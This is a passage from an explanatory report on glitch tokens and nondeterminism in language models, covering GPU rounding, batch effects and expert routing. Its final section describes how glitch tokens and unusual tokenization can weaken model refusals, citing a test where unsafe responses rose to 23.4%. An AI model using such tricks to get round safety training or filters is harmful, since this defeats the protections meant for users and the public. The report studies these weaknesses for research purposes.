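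Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each group counts as a failure to repeat. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 60%, greedy decoding chooses the wrong token. The correct token then fails Tang and colleagues' test, even though 30% is far above Land and Bartolo's 1% limit. Their prompts also make the task easier by showing the model many copies of the answer.

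Tang and colleagues include incomplete UTF-8 tokens, which Land and Bartolo leave out. Land and Bartolo's procedure also tests at most 2% of a vocabulary, so it cannot confirm a larger share as glitch tokens. This limit made little difference in OLMo, where testing almost every token still confirmed only about 0.4%.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Land and Bartolo cautiously estimate the number of severely under-trained tokens, while Tang and colleagues measure more broadly how often a model mishandles single tokens, for any reason. Tang and colleagues' figure also depends on the model's ability. Llama-3.1-8B fails on 22,026 tokens, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary, fails on 15,878.

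Many of the tokens in the broad group also cause failures in more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 flagged tokens for each of five models and put them in questions about named things, in sentences to copy and in code to complete. On average, 70.7% of the tokens led to a failure in at least one of the three tasks. They sampled only flagged tokens, so the figure does not show how often the models would fail with ordinary ones.

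### How often ordinary text contains them

A user can produce a glitch token by accident. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", an icon library's name written without a space. The tokenizer turned it into a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. When the name included the space, the model described the library.

Such accidents are uncommon in standard tests of general ability. Tang and colleagues checked four benchmarks against the flagged tokens of all ten models and found at least one such token in 1.9% of the items on average. The share was 0.6% in GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 1.4% in ARC-Challenge (science questions), 2.7% in MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and 7.6% in HumanEval (programming problems). The HumanEval figure may be higher because code contains many joined words and unusual strings of symbols.

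Li and colleagues had reported much higher frequencies in 2024. They counted tokens rather than items in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and found that glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text on average. If 2% of tokens were glitch tokens, spread randomly, a 100-token passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.9% of benchmark items, even allowing for the different texts and models.

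This is probably because Li and colleagues' lists include some very common tokens, such as "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which the model Vicuna-13B misspelled. A few such tokens can make up a large share of a text, whereas a name like " SolidGoldMagikarp" hardly ever appears.

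## Why can the same prompt give different text at temperature zero?

If two runs of a prompt produce different text under greedy decoding, their logits must have differed first, whether or not the prompt contains a glitch token. Both runs use the same prompt and model weights, but the hardware adds long lists of numbers in a different order. Computers round after every addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

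### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Thinking Machines illustrates the rounding with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The numbers 1230 and 23.4 both fit, but their sum, 1253.4, does not, so the computer stores 1250.

Suppose the computer then adds another 23.4. The exact result is 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. If it had added the two small numbers first, it would have got 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 is 1276.8, which rounds to 1280. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), as it would in exact arithmetic.

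Longer sums have many more possible results. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero and summed them in 10,000 random orders. The computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

The errors grow when a format keeps fewer digits. Scientific software often uses the 32-bit format float32, but many developers run language models in the 16-bit formats float16 or bfloat16 to save memory and time. Bfloat16 keeps fewer digits than float16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half of that step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 separately, each is less than half of the step, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In float32,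 both orders give the same result.

### How other people's requests change the order

Most of the numbers inside a language model are sums of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) calculates them on many cores at once. Small GPU programs called kernels divide the work between these cores, and the fastest way to divide it depends on how much work there is.

A large batch of requests has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can calculate whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a kernel can split each sum between cores. It might divide 4,000 products into four groups of 1,000, give each group to a different core, and add the four subtotals at the end. The exact total is the same, but the rounding happens at different points.

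In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel that calculates a table of 1,024 by 1,024 results in blocks of 128 by 128 has only 64 blocks to distribute, too few to use a whole GPU. Batch size can also affect which hardware instruction a kernel uses. An instruction that processes 256 rows at once wastes most of its capacity on a batch of 32, so the software may switch to a smaller instruction, which may add the products in a different order.

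The result of the attention step can depend on how much of the text is cached, as well as on the number of requests. Servers cache the results for text they have already processed, and some kernels handle the cached text and the new text separately. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. A text of 128 tokens fills exactly four blocks. But if 80 of the tokens are cached and 48 are new, the kernel needs three blocks for the cached part and two for the new part, so it groups the sum differently for the same text.

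A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on which or how many other requests share the batch. Ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU isn't batch-invariant. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a table of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should have been identical but differed by as much as 1,669. This test exaggerates the effect because its inputs range from −1,000 to 1,000 and produce huge products that mostly cancel out.

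On a public service, the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. It can change partway through an answer because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, servers may regroup requests as they generate each token. Users can't see or control this. Thinking Machines considers the changing load the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero, and expects the same on other types of processor.

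The effect can be avoided despite rounding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same operation on NVIDIA and Apple processors. Batching changed the results on the NVIDIA processors but left them identical to the last bit on Apple's. Kernels can therefore be batch-invariant if they always add in the same order, though this may make them slower.

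### The explanation that blames random timing

In an older explanation, which also starts from rounding, the order of addition changes because the cores of a GPU finish their work at unpredictable times and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. If this explanation is right, even a request processed alone could give different logits each time. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of addition as "determined by thread scheduling", where a thread is one of the many small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel.

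Such races do exist. When several cores add to the same total, a kernel can use an operation called an atomic add, which guarantees that every contribution is included but doesn't fix their order. Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines article, accepts this but argues that it doesn't explain the behaviour of language models. He quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of this incomplete explanation.

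His argument concerns the forward pass, which computes the logits from the input tokens. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute a whole one by itself, and when a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the subtotals in a fixed order with little slowdown. Atomic adds remain common in one part of training, where avoiding them would make the computation significantly slower, but a model does not perform that step when answering a request.

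If random timing were the cause, repeating an identical calculation should sometimes change the result, but the repeated matrix multiplication described earlier gave the same result every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested whole models by running every text twice on its own before they tested the effect of batching. The chosen token never changed in any valid run, although it did change when they put the same texts into a batch.

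The older explanation can still be correct for particular kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a classic method of splitting sums that does use atomic adds, so the order of addition depends on which part finishes first. But they agree that repeated runs on a single device typically give the same result. The two explanations are hard for a user to tell apart because the answers change in either case. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins had no information about the kernels behind GPT-3, so they could not have known which explanation applied.

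### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from answers that continued with "Queens" and diverged later.

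When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels instead of the standard ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the best evidence for its explanation, because fixing the order of addition removed all of the variation. But the test used only one prompt and one model, and another prompt could produce many more or far fewer than 80 different texts with the standard kernels.

A larger batch doesn't necessarily make a change more likely. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and together with 127 other prompts. Only the batch of 8 changed the text, starting at token 58. This could happen if kernels switch methods at certain batch sizes and the method used for 32 and 128 happens to give the same tokens as a single request. But when Verma repeated the series five times, Qwen3-8B produced the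 same text in every run. Batching may therefore change an answer, but a batch of 8 doesn't reliably do so.

### When a small difference changes the token

Rounding differences change the logits at many steps, but they usually don't change the text, because they matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Let g be the logit gap between these two tokens when a request runs alone. Running the request in a batch changes the gap by δ, which may be positive or negative, and the model picks the other token if g + δ is below zero.

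The number format can make such a change larger. Bfloat16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit near 10 can be 10 or 10.0625 but nothing in between. The dividing line is 10.03125. Suppose two tokens, A and B, have scores of 10.033 and 10.028 before the final rounding. In a second run, the earlier sums happen in a different order, and the scores come out as 10.030 and 10.032:

| | A before rounding | A as stored | B before rounding | B as stored | Token chosen |
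|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 10.033 | 10.0625 | 10.028 | 10.0000 | A |
| Second run | 10.030 | 10.0000 | 10.032 | 10.0625 | B |

The scores moved by only a few thousandths, but A went from leading by 0.0625 in the stored values to trailing by 0.0625. If only A's score had changed, both stored logits would have been exactly 10, and the software would have broken the tie by its fixed rule.

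Yuan and colleagues recorded a case of this in bfloat16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and it wrote "have". The gap between the two logits was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A change of 0.125 is two bfloat16 steps for logits between 8 and 16, or one step for logits between 16 and 32.

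### How often tokens flip

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, in float16 on passages of a fixed length, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and recorded its top logits at every position. The model predicted each next token of the existing text rather than generating its own, so a flip at one position could not affect later ones.

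The chosen token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 steps (4.3% of the total) where the gap was below 0.05, so the token changed at about one in 23 of those steps.

They repeated the measurement in all three number formats on an NVIDIA L4 card:

| Format | Smallest nonzero change in the gap | Typical change in the gap | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
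| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 |
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The smallest changes almost exactly match the spacing between storable values in each format. Each extra binary digit of precision halves that spacing. Float16 has three more digits than bfloat16, so its spacing is eight times smaller. Float32 has 13 more digits than float16, so its spacing is 8,192 times smaller again. In the two 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps did not change, because the error was too small to reach the next storable value.

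Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no sign that rounding error is larger at uncertain steps, where the model's probabilities are spread more evenly across tokens. They compared the most uncertain tenth of steps with the least uncertain tenth, and the changes in the gap were about a quarter smaller at the uncertain steps. Uncertain steps are therefore more likely to flip because their gaps are narrower, not because the arithmetic is less accurate there. These comparisons come from a single small model.

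Batch size also had little effect on the typical size of the changes, which varied by just 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, probably because the software added numbers the same way for all three. The changes look more like the results of a few alternative calculations than random noise, although a user can't predict which calculation a request will get.

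Flip rates depend heavily on test conditions. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested 256-token passages in bfloat16, batching changed the gap at more than half of the steps. With 512-token passages, it changed nothing at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, the results were stable in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. Someone who tested only 512-token passages would wrongly conclude that the model was fully repeatable. The researchers therefore argue that a flip rate is meaningless without the batch size and text length.

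They cite earlier research that found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five larger models. Their own rough measurements found rates of 0.42% and 1.04% in two models with about 7 billion parameters.

### How rare flips add up

A flip rate below 1% sounds harmless, but an answer has many steps. If each step has a probability p of flipping and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is

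1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

A single flip is enough to make two texts different. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a flip, a 100-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of over 99%.

Measurements on real answers are close to this estimate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems and had it answer 256 of them, both alone and in batches of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere between the two conditions. The chosen token changed at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or roughly 0.65%. At that rate, the formula predicts a difference in about 54% of answers.

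The formula works less well for a single prompt, because the risk is concentrated at the steps with a near tie, and those steps are the same in every run until the texts separate. If each step of the answers about Feynman had an independent 0.5% risk of a flip, only about 60% of runs would get through 102 tokens without one, but all 1,000 did. Those 102 tokens evidently contained no tie close enough to flip. On the same server, one prompt can therefore give the same answer every time while another's answer changes often.

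### Different hardware and software

The order of addition depends on the type of GPU as well as on batch size, because kernel libraries choose different methods for different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA models, the A100, L40S and H100, with identical inputs and float32 arithmetic. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Whenever two GPUs gave different output, at least 88% of the individual results differed, though only by tiny amounts.

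Some of this variation comes from the hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs contain special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, whose internal rounding is undocumented and differs between generations. The rest comes from software that adapts to the device. Some kernels time several methods and keep the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three GPUs for nine matrix sizes, and the same method was fastest on all three GPUs for only three sizes. Repeating the search on the same GPU changed the selected method for one size, because two methods were almost equally fast.

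The number of GPUs matters because a large model may be divided between several of them. Each GPU then calculates part of a sum, and four GPUs produce different subtotals from two. Yuan and colleagues tested both numbers and measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied. On the L40S, it usually varied more with four GPUs than with two, but on the A100 there was no consistent pattern. Overall, the probability varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and slightly more with smaller batches than with larger ones. In bfloat16, it typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points between configurations, not far from the shift of about 1% that a reader reported to Rumbelow and Watkins in 2023.

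Even on one GPU, the choice of software for the attention step can change the text. Verma gave 256 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B using two attention programs, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. Both perform the same mathematical operation, but the model's text differed between them on 52% to 55% of the problems. When Verma repeated runs with the same program, fewer than 1% of the answers changed. The difference rate between the two programs was 39% for a Llama model and 43% for a Mistral model.

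Reusing cached results had an effect of similar size. Many servers store the results for the opening of a prompt, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse them when another request begins with the same words. Turning on caching changed between 30% and 52% of the answers in Verma's tests of the same three models. A user who sends the same prompt twice could get different answers, because the server may process the whole prompt the first time and use the cache the second time.

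Sometimes the prompt has changed without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so when their tests ran past midnight, the model received different tokens for what looked like the same question. Up to 37.6% of the answers then differed between GPUs, even in a set-up that otherwise showed no differences. They had to keep the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

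### Choosing between experts

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also change which parts of the model process a token. Each expert layer contains many sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for every token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. If the router picks two experts and the second and third have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can replace one with the other. Because the two experts have different weights, the resulting change may be far larger than the original rounding difference.

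Much of the evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has generated. Developers often generate the text with one program and then recalculate its probabilities with another. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, says that small numerical differences between the two programs can change which experts are chosen, separately at each layer and for each token. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem for tokens whose router scores are close to a boundary between experts.

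Developers can reduce the mismatch by recording which experts each token used during generation and forcing the training program to use the same ones, as described in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). *Relax* (2026) reports that the method reduced the difference in log-probabilities between the two programs by about 38% in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Changes of expert were therefore a substantial cause of the mismatch, but more than half of it remained.

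These results compare two different programs, whose outputs may differ more than those of two batches on the same server. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested the router more directly by adding small amounts of noise. The noise changed which experts the router selected, and some layers were much more sensitive than others. But the noise was artificial, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary batching changes the selection.

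Verma compared complete answers from models with and without experts, using a single prompt in the same five batch conditions as before and repeating the test five times. Of the models without experts, Qwen3-8B produced one distinct text and Qwen3-14B produced two. Of the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B also produced two, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8. This fits the idea that expert routing makes answers less stable, but the evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways and Verma did not record which experts they used.

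Expert routing need not involve chance. Hydari and Iqbal call it "a routing decision, not a coin flip", although a server that balances load between experts may let other requests influence the decision. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its answers became identical once the order of addition was fixed, so the router may have amplified rounding differences in that test but added no randomness of its own.

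### Different words and different answers

A flip often changes only the wording, for example from "the" to "that". Whether it also changes the result depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The effect was largest when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B took the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME'24) in bfloat16. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations.

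That examination has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Long reasoning also increases the variation. On AIME'24, the model's answers to every problem differed between configurations, first diverging after 46 tokens on average, and the length of an answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on the same examination.

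In float32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave identical answers to all 30 problems in every configuration. But greater precision makes flips rarer, not impossible. On a set of difficult programming problems, 24% of the model's float32 answers still differed somewhere, although the first difference came after about 5,800 tokens on average. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in 32,640 steps, which is compatible with this because a few dozen long answers can contain far more steps than that.

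The wording of many answers can change while overall accuracy stays almost the same. Verma tested three models on five sets of 200 school mathematics problems, with and without reuse of cached text. Between 34% and 47% of the answers differed in wording between the two settings, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

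## Do glitch tokens make outputs vary more at temperature zero?

No published study appears to have tested whether answers change more often with glitch tokens than with ordinary ones. Researchers who study glitch tokens tend to assume that outputs are repeatable. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested whole vocabularies with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, which they say "jointly ensure deterministic output", although neither prevents the effects of batching. Studies of nondeterminism use ordinary text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty included GPT-2 and Pythia, which both have known glitch tokens, but measured the rounding errors on Wikipedia articles.

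Rumbelow and Watkins guessed at an explanation in 2023, and each step of it can still be checked. In their account, a token that hardly appeared in training has a poorly learned embedding, so the model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens. The two leading candidates would then have almost equal logits, and rounding errors would determine which one ranks first. There is reasonable evidence that glitch tokens make predictions less certain, but much less evidence that they produce near ties.

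### From a poor embedding to an uncertain prediction

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In the Jack and Jane example, the probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities.

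In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use high entropy to find glitch tokens. They ask a model to repeat a token and write the start of its reply themselves, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the correct next token is the one in the request. They then measure the entropy at that step.

The search starts from one token and takes the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings. It estimates the entropy for each from how entropy responds to small changes in the embedding, then tests the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

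Wu and colleagues compared this search with Land and Bartolo's ranking, which looks for short embeddings. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates from each method:

| Model | Search by entropy | Ranking by embedding length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,839 | 1,893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,164 | 935 |
| Llama-2-7B | 532 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | 302 | 130 |
| Average of ten models | 980 | 886 |

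The search therefore finds many glitch tokens that embedding length misses, especially in Llama-2-7B. But on average, about half of its candidates were not glitch tokens, partly because some vocabularies contain few of them. Its successes also may not be due to entropy alone, because the search moves between tokens with similar embeddings, and glitch tokens tend to cluster together.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found that average entropy was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones in all ten models. This is the best evidence that glitch tokens make a model's predictions less certain, but part of the difference follows from the definitions. A model that can repeat a word usually gives it nearly all the probability, so normal tokens are bound to have low entropy in this test. An average also doesn't show whether most glitch tokens have high entropy or only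 some.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared the model's internal activity on these tokens with its activity on an equal number of normal ones, in every layer. They recorded the attention weights, which set how much each position in the text contributes to the result at another, and values from the multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

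With normal tokens, most attention weights were low and the perceptron values formed a compact group. With glitch tokens, the attention weights were distributed more irregularly and the perceptron values were widely scattered. The differences were largest in the layers near the output. Zhang and colleagues found similar contrasts in two other models. In Qwen-7B, for example, the attention weights were mainly below 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

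These findings show that glitch tokens disturb the model's calculations, but not that they make its predictions less certain. The "noise" that Zhang and colleagues measured was variation from one token to another, not from one run to the next. A particular glitch token could produce the same unusual values every time and lead to a confident wrong answer.

Tang and colleagues measured how glitch tokens affect a model's predictions of the text that follows. They sampled 1,000 glitch tokens for each of ten models and used another model to write passages containing them. They then replaced each glitch token with several better-learned tokens that spell the same string. The next 32 tokens were identical in both versions, so any change in how well the model predicted them came from the replacement.

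They measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. The replacement lowered the loss on those 32 tokens by 3.8% on average. For example, an average loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.924, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 13.5% to 14.6%.

That is a small effect for a typical flagged token, but it is an average, and the effect could be larger close to the glitch token. If the whole improvement in this example came from one of the 32 tokens, that token would become about 11 times as likely. Tang and colleagues also define glitch tokens very broadly, so the effect may be larger for severely under-trained tokens.

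A model that confidently predicts the wrong word has a high loss but low entropy, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a more uncertain prediction. The result suggests that glitch tokens give the model less useful information, but it doesn't show that they make its predictions more uncertain.

### An uncertain prediction need not be a close one

A token flip depends on the gap between the top two logits, not on the entropy. At a temperature of 1, this gap equals ln(p₁ / p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading tokens. Two invented predictions show how different the two measures can be:

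| | Leading token | Second token | Other tokens | Entropy | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 40% | 1% | 59 tokens with 1% each | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Prediction B | 50.5% | 49.5% | none | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding would choose the same token every time from prediction A, even though its entropy is more than four times that of prediction B. Prediction B has only two candidates, but a tiny rounding error could change which one ranks first.

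Flips in real answers happen at gaps much closer to prediction B's. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's trained model answered school mathematics problems in bfloat16, half the flips occurred at gaps of 0.125 or less, and none at a gap above 0.5. The median gap across all steps was 6.25.

A tie for the most likely token requires some uncertainty. Two tied tokens can have a probability of at most 50% each, so the entropy must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. But a prediction with much higher entropy can still have one token that is clearly more likely than the others.

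In ordinary text, uncertainty and near ties tend to occur together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that steps with higher entropy usually had more nearly tied candidates. They also found that further training on text similar to the test material reduced flips by 22%, even though the training didn't specifically aim to widen the gaps between candidates.

This training result is probably the closest evidence for the 2023 explanation as a whole, because the model's choices became more stable as it learned the material better. But the training affected the model's predictions throughout the text. A glitch token is one poorly learned item in a prompt of otherwise familiar tokens, so its effect could be much smaller or limited to a few steps.

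The consistent answers from 2023 show that glitch tokens don't always produce near ties. davinci-instruct-beta answered "Deity" to all twelve versions of the request to repeat " Dragonbound". Rewording a request normally changes the logits far more than rounding does, so the logit for "Deity" was presumably well above the others.

Other models gave equally stable answers to " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), an exchange on social media, one participant reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 "very reliably" repeated it as "distribute". text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", while code-davinci-002 often used both words. The two words may have had similar probabilities in code-davinci-002 and less similar ones in the other models. But the participant gave no temperature, so random sampling could also explain code-davinci-002's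 use of both.

This stability is possible because an under-trained embedding is still a fixed list of numbers. The model's layers turn it into a particular hidden vector, which may give one wrong token a much higher score than any other.

### Does a glitch token increase the rounding error?

A glitch token could cause more flips by making the rounding errors larger, even if the gap stayed the same. The available measurements don't support this, since rounding errors were slightly smaller at uncertain steps than at confident ones (see the previous section).

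Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested two properties that resemble the disturbances Zhang and colleagues found. The first, how evenly attention is spread over many positions, had practically no relationship to the error across 24,480 measurements. They had expected that more even attention might increase the error, because more terms then contribute to each sum. The second was the overall size of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The tenth of steps with the largest activations had errors 28% smaller than the tenth with the smallest.

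Measurements of probabilities can give a different impression. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities hardly vary between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but vary noticeably in between. This doesn't mean that the logits are less accurate in the middle range. With two candidates, a small change δ in the gap changes the leader's probability p by approximately

p(1 − p)δ

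The same numerical error changes a probability much more when the model is uncertain. If the gap changes by 0.084, the typical amount in bfloat16, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.1 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by only 0.08 points.

If glitch tokens behave like ordinary text, then they can make flips more common only by narrowing the gap. But they may behave differently. These measurements did not involve glitch tokens, and the results for attention and activations come from one small model. The unusual values that Zhang and colleagues observed could lie outside the range covered by ordinary text.

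Mixture-of-experts models may be another exception, because a glitch token might give two experts nearly equal routing scores, and a rounding error can then have a much larger effect. There is no published test of this either.

### How close the banana and the robot must have been

In the most famous example of 2023, the request to repeat " guiActiveUn" produced two answers about equally often. Ordinary flip rates are too low to explain this. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a flip, a ten-token reply has about a 5% chance of changing (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

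An unusually close tie at one step explains the example better than a higher flip rate at every step. At a flip rate of 6.7% per step, half of all ten-token replies would change, but they would change in different places and produce many different texts instead of two.

Most near ties are not close enough to produce an even split. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, only about one in 23 of the steps with a gap below 0.05 flipped. That test compared two conditions, whereas OpenAI's servers may have processed the " guiActiveUn" request under many more. An even split means the conditions favouring each token were about equally common, so the gap must have been small enough for the differences between conditions to reverse it.

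In 2023, a reader reported a shift of about 1% between calls. If this means one percentage point for a token near 50%, the formula above implies that the gap changed by about 0.04, which is between the typical changes in float16 and bfloat16. So if rounding caused the split, the logits of "not" and "a" were probably within a few hundredths of each other.

Ties this close also occur in ordinary text, but a glitch token may make one more likely by turning an easy request into an open-ended one. If a user asks a model to repeat "table", the right answer gets nearly all the probability, so rounding can't change it. If the model can't identify the string, it may have several plausible ways to begin a reply.

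Glitch tokens might therefore make requests for repetition less stable than ordinary words do, but no less stable than a request for a story. Comparing repetition of glitch tokens with story requests would be a much stricter test of whether the tokens have an unusual effect.

The size of the gaps depends heavily on the type of task. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that roughly 80% of steps had a gap below 4 when two models with about 7 billion parameters and no instruction training predicted general text, compared with 41% when a small instruction-trained model answered mathematics problems. The models also differed in size and training, but the researchers found that size had little effect.

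### Other explanations for the 2023 answers

An accidental change to the prompt could make a model look nondeterministic. Rumbelow and Watkins published one answer to a prompt that contained a stray quotation mark, and removing the mark gave a much less interesting reply. Such a slip could explain why outputs differ when a prompt is retyped, but not when the identical prompt is rerun.

OpenAI could also have changed the model without announcing it. This is a good explanation for ChatGPT's changing answers to " Smartstocks", but a weaker one for the banana and robot answers. Rumbelow and Watkins don't give the order of those answers, but if they were mixed together, OpenAI would have had to run two versions of davinci-instruct-beta at the same time.

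Other features of OpenAI's service could produce the same pattern without any change to the model. Suppose the company ran davinci-instruct-beta on two types of GPU and sent half of the requests to each. One type could always produce the banana and the other always the robot. This explanation still depends on rounding and a narrow gap, but the gap would only have to be smaller than the difference in rounding between the two types of GPU. The even split would reflect how OpenAI divided its traffic. Nobody outside the company could check the hardware, the number format or the batch sizes.

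Selective attention is harder to rule out. People remember a change from an insult to an evasion, but few would notice an ordinary answer changing from "the" to "that". Rumbelow and Watkins also tried many prompts, 1,596 according to their follow-up (133 tokens with twelve wordings each). If 5% of ten-token replies change between two server conditions, about 80 of those prompts would give varying answers even if glitch tokens had no special effect.

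That would be enough to justify their statement that "many" prompts gave nondeterministic answers. The estimate is rough because nobody has measured the flip rate of davinci-instruct-beta, which could be higher or lower than 0.5% per step for short replies. An even split between two answers should be much rarer than an occasional change, but a few even splits among almost 1,600 prompts would not be surprising.

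## Do glitch tokens weaken refusals and content filters?

Glitch tokens probably weaken refusals. In a 2026 test, models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of harmful requests containing glitch tokens. The figure fell to 6.1% when the researchers replaced most of the glitch tokens with better-learned tokens that spell the same text. There is much less evidence on content filters.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, as it learned to do in training. A content filter is a separate program, such as a list of rules or a second model, that checks the text going into or coming out of the model. Researchers often use "guardrails" or "safety mechanisms" for either one. A request can pass the filter and still be refused, or the filter may block a request the model would have answered, so results for one don't apply to the other.

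### Why a model might fail to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by making refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The tokenizer splits the training requests in its usual way, so the model learns to refuse text split that way. The same text can be split differently, as when "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens instead of one. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that harmful requests split in sufficiently unusual ways could draw unsafe responses from models, even though the wording was the same and the requests needed no glitch tokens.

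Refusal therefore depends partly on whether the request reaches the model in a familiar form. With a glitch token, the text is split into tokens in the usual way, but the model has learned too little about one of them. Refusal training may not carry over to such input either.

According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), a model's safety training mainly affects the probabilities of the first few tokens it writes. Once those tokens begin a refusal, the rest of it usually follows. A glitch token could therefore change the whole response by disrupting only those first few tokens.

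A glitch token leads to dangerous help only if it stops the model from refusing but leaves it able to answer the request. The model that interpreted "TheNitrome" as a curry had misread the question completely. If a model misreads a harmful request that badly, its answer will be useless.

### Why a filter might fail

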